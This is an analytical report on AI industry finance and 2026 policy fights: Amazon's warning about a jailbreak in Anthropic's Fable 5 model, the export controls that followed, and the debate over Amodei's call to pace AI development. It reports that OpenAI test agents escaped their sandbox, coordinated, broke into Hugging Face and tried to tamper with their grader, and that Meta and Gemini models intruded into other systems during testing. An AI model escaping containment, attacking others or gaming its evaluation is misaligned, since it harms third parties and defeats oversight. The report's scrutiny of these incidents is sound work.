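In these arrangements a supplier lowers the price of building now, so a lab that might have waited for cheaper chips or the results of a safety review has a reason to order earlier. The supplier profits from the sale and also gains a stake in the lab's growth. A guarantor pays only if the customer can't, so Nvidia stands to lose from anything that badly reduces the income of the companies it has guaranteed.

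By late 2026 suppliers were helping even the richest buyers. Meta planned to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Alphabet has a similar relationship with Anthropic, which has committed to using up to a million Google chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026).

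The critics usually draw a comparison with Lucent, an American telephone-equipment maker that lent its customers billions of dollars in the late 1990s. Its sales looked excellent until many of those customers failed, and Lucent lost the loans and the orders. Burry and the short-seller Jim Chanos raised similar concerns about AI in 2025. They worry that investors mistake money circulating among the companies for outside demand, and that the companies would all get into trouble at once.

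Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025, saying that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue. Defenders add that a supplier with spare cash is a natural investor in a growing customer, and that Nvidia's investments are small next to its sales. It bought $58.1 billion of AI companies' stock in nine months of 2026, which is about half of its revenue for a single quarter. Demand from Jassy's customers, who were asking for more chips than he could supply, also supports the defenders' case.

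The disagreement depends largely on how much of the money comes from people outside the circle, such as a bank that pays for Claude or a student who subscribes to ChatGPT. Both labs have a lot of this revenue, which many of Lucent's failed customers never had, so outright collapse is less likely. But the labs' contracts are larger than their current sales can support, and the difference has to come from growth or investors. Nvidia's denial is also less convincing now, given the guarantees it took on over the following year.

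Paper gains on shareholdings make big technology firms look as if they have more money to spend than they do. In the second quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, while its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was negative. Amazon could spend that gain on data centres only by selling the shares or borrowing against them. Such gains can also reverse. In the following quarter Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, which it attributed to its stake in SpaceX.

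## June to August 2026: Amazon's warning about an Anthropic model

In the quarter when Amazon recorded those gains on Anthropic, Amazon researchers found a weakness in Anthropic's newest model, and the US government responded by restricting the model. Andy Jassy reportedly told officials about the weakness himself. Most of Amazon's ties to Anthropic gave it a reason to keep the model on sale, and only their rivalry gave it a reason to want the model restricted.

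### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April 2026, but only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general use. Amazon and Microsoft were among the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing, the release programme, which let companies find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them.

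On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including automatic filters to block requests that look like hacking. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 through Bedrock and recommended it for work in finance, law and engineering (AWS, 2026).

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to their two sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June, on a call with White House officials scheduled for another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger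 to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models.

The contact was less casual according to the sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), who say Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

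Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls. No foreign national could use either model without US permission. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher who studies such controls, complained that the order would stop even Canadian and British staff from doing research, according to Reuters' *Amazon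 voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Anthropic, Sacks and Amazon

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a product over such a narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the standard to everyone. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

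David Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had imposed the control "reluctantly" after Dario Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks also denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

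An unnamed senior official was harsher, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Sacks and Anthropic agree that the company thought the finding was minor and would not pull the model over it. They disagree about how serious the finding was, and Anthropic's side also disputes how much warning it got.

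Amazon would not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic. "It's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks," a spokesperson said, adding that Amazon does not share the details. This implies that the government asked for Amazon's advice, and an unnamed source told Politico that it did. Nolan, however, considers it unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative.

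Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms Amazon's part in finding the jailbreak, stating that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. Accounts of Jassy's personal role still rely on unnamed sources, though several news organisations reported it separately. In an interview on 19 June, President Trump said "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in, according to Business Pundit's *Last week Anthropic was a national security threat*. That description fits Amazon, but it also fits Google, and Trump did not mention Jassy.

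At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. His account is possible, since Anthropic says the government helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers consider both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the original ones justified an emergency order.

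Officials had other reasons to be uneasy about Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that the company had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos after the administration approved an earlier list. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the same report, which Herrera and Nolan summarise. Amazon's warning therefore probably prompted a decision that parts of the government already wanted to make.

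### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government made its first concession on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after more than 18 days offline, first on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, so these resellers may have waited a little longer.

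To get the export restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter recorded an agreement to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

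During the shutdown Anthropic also tested whether less capable models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not entirely independent.

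Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores each one on four things:

- how much capability it adds beyond what existing tools offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others can find it

With a shared scale, a company like Amazon could give an official a jailbreak's score, which would be more useful than reporting only that it had found one. The scale would also have helped Anthropic in June because, if Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on added capability. The scale is voluntary and would not limit how fast anyone builds models.

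Labs' participation in government review of new models has become harder to describe as voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a scheme in which labs could choose to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out. One person familiar with the events told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first, but said it did not think this should become the long-term default.

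Microsoft had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, and the platform companies had spent 2025 asking for federal rules in place of state ones. In June, the federal government instead sent a private letter to one company, without a review by other departments. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

### Why Amazon might have done it

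The shutdown probably cost Amazon very little in sales, because it removed only one model from Amazon's catalogue for under three weeks and customers could still buy Anthropic's other models. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was at much greater risk. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. If Amazon's stake was about the same as in November, a 10% fall in that valuation would have cost it roughly $14 billion on paper. A longer ban would also have worried investors in other companies. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who wrote that a longer ban would not be "great news for U.S. tech firms".

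Jassy may not have foreseen any of this. Nobody had used export controls against a commercial AI model in this way before, so he could reasonably have expected the government to ask for a quiet fix. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear what he expected, although he almost certainly knew that Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms.

Concern for cloud customers is the motive closest to Amazon's own explanation. A tool that helps attackers find software flaws threatens companies whose systems run in Amazon's data centres, and Amazon would have to deal with the consequences. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic before it told the government, and Jassy reportedly spoke about every lab's models, which suggests that Amazon wasn't singling out one company. The calls from at least five other companies suggest that they shared the worry. The main evidence against this motive is Anthropic's finding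 that older models could do the same things. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to protect customers. But Amazon may not have known that on 11 June, two days after the launch.

Government business could also have influenced Amazon. Its spokesperson mentioned its public-sector customers, and a supplier that kept quiet about a security problem would risk losing their trust. The administration had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, so Amazon had a recent example of how a bad relationship with Washington could hurt a company. This evidence is circumstantial, and Herrera and Nolan, Axios and Reuters name no contract that depended on the warning. If officials did ask for Amazon's opinion, as Politico's source claimed, Amazon would have found it awkward to refuse or to leave out the jailbreak.

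There is even less evidence that Amazon acted out of rivalry. Its Nova models compete with Claude, and Trump called the informant a competitor, but he was describing the company and did not explain its motive. Customers who could not get Fable 5 were more likely to turn to another Claude model, or to OpenAI or Google, than to Nova, so Amazon would have been risking a very large shareholding for a few extra Nova sales. Amazon also reportedly told Anthropic about the problem first, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to hurt Anthropic, though that reporting relied heavily on people familiar with Amazon.

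Security and government relations are therefore the more likely motives, though they are hard to separate for a cloud provider with government customers. Amazon reported a problem with Anthropic's model despite owning a large part of the company, but reporting a flaw in one model is a much smaller step than asking the industry to slow down.

### Staff and test results

Employees of Google and Meta gave another warning in July, when they signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their signatures did not commit their employers. But technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so many signatories probably had some of their own money at stake in how fast the industry moved.

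In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during testing. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had been involved in similar intrusions during testing in May. In these incidents the models themselves broke in, whereas the fear with the Fable 5 jailbreak was that a person might misuse the model.

The Gemini intrusions came before the action against Anthropic. In June, an administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none was more capable than Mythos. That standard is based on capability, so it would not cover a less capable model that breaks into another company during a test.

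## September 2026: The companies divide over slowing down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build AI systems they "may not be able to control", according to *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026). In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion recorded that month, the writer Jasmine Sun said that even pop singers were posting about his warning, and that public anger about data centres had merged with fears about safety.

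Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. All five platform companies responded within a week, but they disagreed with one another about slowing down. Four responded through senior executives and Amazon through a spokesperson.

### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay of nearly 4,000 words. He argued for pacing AI development so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up with what the models can do.

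One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, both at Anthropic and elsewhere. He argued that this process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident at OpenAI in July. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws, using many agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped the closed test environment, coordinated through a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the program grading them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately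 switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

Amodei accepted that the incident had done little economic damage, but he was worried about a more capable group of agents with a similar tendency to misbehave. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast. The objection is fair, because the July incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave together but much weaker evidence of how soon they could do so on that scale.

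Amodei had not supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. He now wrote that a pause had made little sense then because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could have learned little from them, but that current models give researchers plenty to study. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used the time well.

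The essay sets out three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, such as the non-profit METR. Besides checking the lab's safety commitments, they report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
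3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other labs. The second step faces a legal obstacle because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). He thought regulating every American frontier company would work best because it would also bind unwilling companies. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

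The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains that for the third step he proposed four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. He also wanted to preserve the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

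Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he expected that progress would still seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also did not promise in September that Anthropic would slow down alone. The company's only unconditional commitment was to admit evaluators, who can report a broken promise but cannot enforce limits on the pace of development that nobody has agreed to. The blogger thezvi criticised Anthropic for this from the cautious side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that it was still racing towards superintelligence with woefully inadequate safeguards.

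### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The heads of the rival labs responded the same weekend. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed the essay on X within hours. "The details need working through, but the direction is correct," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times. He connected the essay to Google DeepMind's recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could write the common rules in Amodei's second step. But in the quoted post, Hassabis neither promised to admit embedded evaluators nor named a limit that Google would accept.

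The accounts of who backed the essay do not mention Sundar Pichai. The Straits Times lists Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, among the leaders who favoured a more measured approach, and Hindustan Times also names only him from Google. In October Pichai was still putting frontier research ahead of short-term cloud revenue. This is compatible with Hassabis's position, since a lab can spend heavily on research and still test its models for longer. But Google's support for pacing came from its leading scientist, and Pichai, who approves the spending, did not publicly repeat it.

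Satya Nadella gave Microsoft's answer on X on 13 September. He wrote that superintelligence was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. He said Microsoft welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", along with ideas like embedded evaluators and efforts to make this "more than just talk".

Most of the post was about who would control the technology. Nadella wanted AI's benefits to spread faster across countries, communities and companies. He wanted room for both closed and open models, and said businesses should be able to put their own knowledge into models they control without depending on any one provider. He wrote that development "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and called for broad representation, including from universities. He also said Microsoft would publish a code of conduct for its MAI models the next day for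 public consultation.

Accelerating the spread of AI can be compatible with pacing its development, since a hospital can adopt an existing model while the lab takes longer over the next one. Open models are harder to reconcile with pacing because a developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, and an evaluator sitting in its offices can't see what other people do with the copies. If the most capable models were open, a pacing agreement would have to apply mostly before release.

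Nadella's conditions also suited Microsoft, which resells many developers' models and had spent years trying to depend less on OpenAI. His support was weaker than Altman's on admitting evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do it, while Nadella welcomed the idea in his post but did not say whether Microsoft would do it for MAI.

### Huang, from the stage to CBS

On Monday 14 September, President Trump phoned Jensen Huang while Huang was speaking at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by a group of venture capitalists, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax", said they helped China among others, and praised data centres. Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* reports that he acknowledged "we have to be a little bit careful" but said this did not mean stopping an industry.

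Accounts differ on whether Huang or Trump said "we're not going to let that happen", the most quoted line of the call. According to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, Huang told Trump that he was right and said the line, and the audience applauded. International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk* attributes it to Trump, straight after his complaint about China. Huang agreed with Trump in any case. He said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, described the two as increasingly clear in rejecting "AI doomerism".

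But Huang did not adopt the word "hoax", and the rest of his remarks were more careful than Trump's. He called Coxon courageous and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He objected to predictions of catastrophe, which he said were "not grounded in science". He thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He said labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without the government, and that pausing and pacing were "all voluntary things they could do" if they felt their company was out of control.

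He went further in an interview with CBS News, which published an excerpt on 18 September and planned to broadcast the interview in full on 20 September. Asked whether AI progress should slow, he answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He said there was zero chance that the world would end by 2030. The Free Press Journal reports that he also said Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready or deliver anything unsafe.

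Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees a clear hardening between the two positions. The headline has the wrong month. Huang made the remark about pacing on 14 September, so only four days separate it from the CBS excerpt. His August comments point the same way as his later ones. On Nvidia's earnings call on 26 August, he told analysts that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and described how agents reflect on each task and update their own instructions to improve (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*). He presented this self-improvement as a sign of progress, two and a half weeks before Amodei gave it as a reason to slow down.

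Huang's position probably changed less than Dina suggests. On 14 September he had suggested a pause as a remedy for a lab in trouble, not as something the whole industry should do together. But if nobody has a scientific basis for predicting a catastrophe, he has none for putting its probability at zero.

### Zuckerberg and Amazon

On Tuesday 15 September Mark Zuckerberg joined Huang in distancing himself from the labs. Both men argued that individual companies were responsible for assessing and controlling any risks from AI, The Straits Times reports. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay is evidence that a company can hold a model back without an agreement, but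 it doesn't show how long Meta would wait if a rival were about to launch a better one.

Amazon had stayed silent until late on Wednesday 16 September, when it called for rigorous testing and strong safeguards without endorsing a slowdown. "There are risks if that doesn't happen collectively," the spokesperson said. The Straits Times takes "that" to mean progress in developing AI, though it could also refer to releasing models only when they are safe. On either reading, Amazon thought that companies had to act together, which Nvidia's Huang and Meta's Zuckerberg had not conceded, but it did not specify what the companies should do.

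### Is safety an ordinary engineering problem?

Huang gave the fullest version of the case against slowing down at the All-In Summit. He separated faults that have happened from scenarios about the end of civilisation, according to Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*. He said engineers could find the root cause of a fault, fix it and prevent it from recurring, using sandboxes (closed test environments) and independent testing similar to a financial audit. He recalled earlier predictions that had not come true on schedule, such as the claim that AI would replace radiologists. He said the labs with the most computing power were the most likely to uncover faults, and that as they matured into proper engineering organisations they should add monitoring and evaluation instead of stopping work.

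The two sides agree on much of this. Amodei wanted the extra time partly for "operational excellence" and better testing, which are engineering goals too. They disagree about whether the engineers will have enough time. Learning from faults works well as long as each fault is small enough to survive and engineers fix it before the next, larger one. The Hugging Face break-in met those conditions, but if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, the next fault may not.

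Huang's comparison with auditing also supports more regulation than he wanted. Listed companies must be audited, and an auditor who finds false accounts can set off serious penalties. Other branches of engineering are regulated in a similar way. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei had named aviation as his model, with AI models passing technical inspections before release as aircraft do. Even though airlines and manufacturers treat safety as an engineering problem, the Federal Aviation Administration can still ground a plane.

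### Can each company decide for itself?

Nvidia, Meta and Amazon all relied to some degree on the idea that a company should release a product when the product is ready. The developer usually knows more about a model than any outsider, and it has customers and a reputation to lose.

But a test before release comes too late to prevent some of the danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model, and Google's Gemini had also entered other companies' systems during testing. Huang likewise tied strict controls and evaluations to preparing a product for customers, which he argued is entirely separate from self-improvement inside a lab. He said recursive self-improvement is a combination of familiar techniques, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. That may be true, but his separation leaves development inside the lab, the stage Amodei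 was most worried about, without those controls. Amodei's evaluators would therefore examine training as well as the finished model.

Competition also affects how companies judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India after OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, at a time when Microsoft badly wanted to beat Google. Managers may sincerely conclude that a model's remaining risk is acceptable because a rival launches next week, even when their safety team honestly believes the model needs two more months. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams with no ill will towards the public still cut safety if they mind losing.

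Huang's promise never to ship early fits chips better than AI agents, because a buyer of faulty chips will notice, complain and go elsewhere. Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

### Does existing law cover it?

Huang said that month that no new laws were needed. David Sacks, who had defended the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, also replied to Amodei. The guests on *ModelTalk* discussed whether product liability would be enough. Under product liability, a company pays for harm that its defective products cause. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and no official has to decide how fast companies should work.

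The incentive weakens when an accident could cost more than the company can pay. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a lab $5 billion but add a 2% chance of an accident that costs other people $300 billion. The expected damage is $6 billion, so a lab that had to pay all of it would wait. But if the lab could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill is $2 billion, and releasing early leaves it $3 billion ahead. These figures are invented, though the $300 billion is in the range Amodei feared. The problem is smaller for Alphabet or Microsoft, which could pay a much larger bill than a young lab.

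Liability also depends on proving who caused the harm, which would be difficult with a botnet spread across millions of computers. Product liability mainly concerns products that a company has supplied to somebody. OpenAI had not supplied the agents in its July test to anyone, so a victim would probably have to sue on other grounds.

The government did have other powers. Trump wrote on 14 September that his administration had already stopped AI companies from doing bad things, and he named Amodei. The export order against Fable 5 in June had taken the model off the market within hours, though on doubtful legal grounds and only after its release. To act before a release, officials would need to know what was happening inside the lab.

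Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. An evaluator invited by a lab has no such power. The guests on *ModelTalk* also concluded that none of these measures would survive without legislation. The weakness of voluntary evaluators is therefore a reason for a new law, and it counts against Huang's view as much as against Amodei's first step.

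### Would slowing down help China?

Trump told Huang that the calls for a slowdown helped China, and he wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs about six to seven months behind American ones. As a simple illustration, suppose the gap is 6.5 months, both countries now advance equally fast, and American labs drop to half speed while Chinese labs keep their pace. The gap then shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 13 months. The slowdown will have delayed American progress by only 6.5 months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

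ChinaTalk's December 2026 article disputes the assumption that Chinese labs would carry on as before if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs learn from American models by distillation, copy proven methods, and read published American research. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding just behind the leader, and estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. They would gain less from drafting as American labs slowed, and a lab that took the lead would have no one to follow.

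The effect depends on the kind of slowdown. If American labs kept building but held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the balance might hardly change. The article does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the American labs would grow as fast as ever. Limits on computing or on the use of AI to automate research would slow the labs themselves. The author expects such limits to use up much of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

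One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a lab that gives up half its computing falls behind by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step. China is also short of chips. All of this depends on how much Chinese labs gain from following, which nobody outside them can measure precisely.

Amodei's answer was to combine pacing with chip controls. The New Indian Express sees a tension in wanting the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applies a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the size of the gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the players' uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these conditions, both players pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the follower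 sprints to catch up. Amodei assumed the last case, according to the newspaper. In the model, the follower stops sprinting once it sees a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. On this view, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more than the chip controls.

The Chinese reaction gives this some support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described the essay as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers". Trump had objected that a slowdown would help China, while the Global Times objected that the barriers would hold it back, so both can be partly right.

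Verification is a harder problem for Amodei's third step. His model for a "speed limit" on self-improvement was SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The newspaper also notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Embedded evaluators might solve this problem inside American labs that admit them, but they would need similar access in China before either side could rely on a joint limit.

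Even inside one country, someone has to define what the limit applies to. On *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Amodei conceded that companies could game limits on inputs such as computing power.

Slowing down could also delay medical cures, a drawback unrelated to China. Participants in the same discussion considered how far an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Amodei took this seriously, writing that his father had died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. If AI does speed up cures, a one-year delay would leave some patients without them. Whether the delay is justified depends on how large the risk of catastrophe is and how much a year of safety work would reduce it, and neither side estimated that reduction.

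### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, raised a different objection, that coordinated pacing would protect the companies already ahead. Some people who made this argument doubted the danger, but someone who accepts the danger could make it too.

Il Foglio describes the strategy as raising rivals' costs. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators and asks governments to impose the same requirement on its competitors. If the requirement is easier for Anthropic to bear, it gains from a rule that looks like a sacrifice. The newspaper cites the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction and the bootleggers who supported them because they sold illegal drink. The newspaper says Amodei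 is both the preacher and the bootlegger.

Evaluators can be expensive. Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture for the job at $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or 40% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, though a smaller lab would need a smaller team. The same article questions METR's independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

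Supporters of pacing can answer that the rules would apply only to the largest developers. The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Like the California and New York laws, it would exempt most start-ups. Supporters can also argue that a slowdown hurts the leader most, because it gives rivals time to catch up, and that Anthropic was by many accounts the leader.

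The strength of that second answer depends on how the limit is designed. Suppose one lab's best model scores 100 on an agreed capability scale and a rival's scores 80. A ceiling of 110, which no lab may pass until its safety work meets a standard, lets the rival close most or all of the gap. Limiting every lab to ten points of progress a year keeps the gap at 20 while the limit lasts. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, which sounds more like the second design, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was trying to reassure companies that might refuse to take part, but a challenger could reasonably read that sentence as a promise to preserve the current ranking.

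The antitrust waiver deserves the most suspicion because it would let the largest competitors meet and agree on how quickly to improve their products. That danger would be much smaller if the waiver covered only safety tests and training limits, and if a public body approved and published any agreement between the labs. The American Conservative calls open models possibly the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI, so any rule that made it harder to release weights would also remove some of the strongest competition. Nadella expressed a milder form of this concern when he insisted on open models and on more than "a handful of entities."

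Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. But a rule can benefit the companies that sought it and still reduce a real danger.

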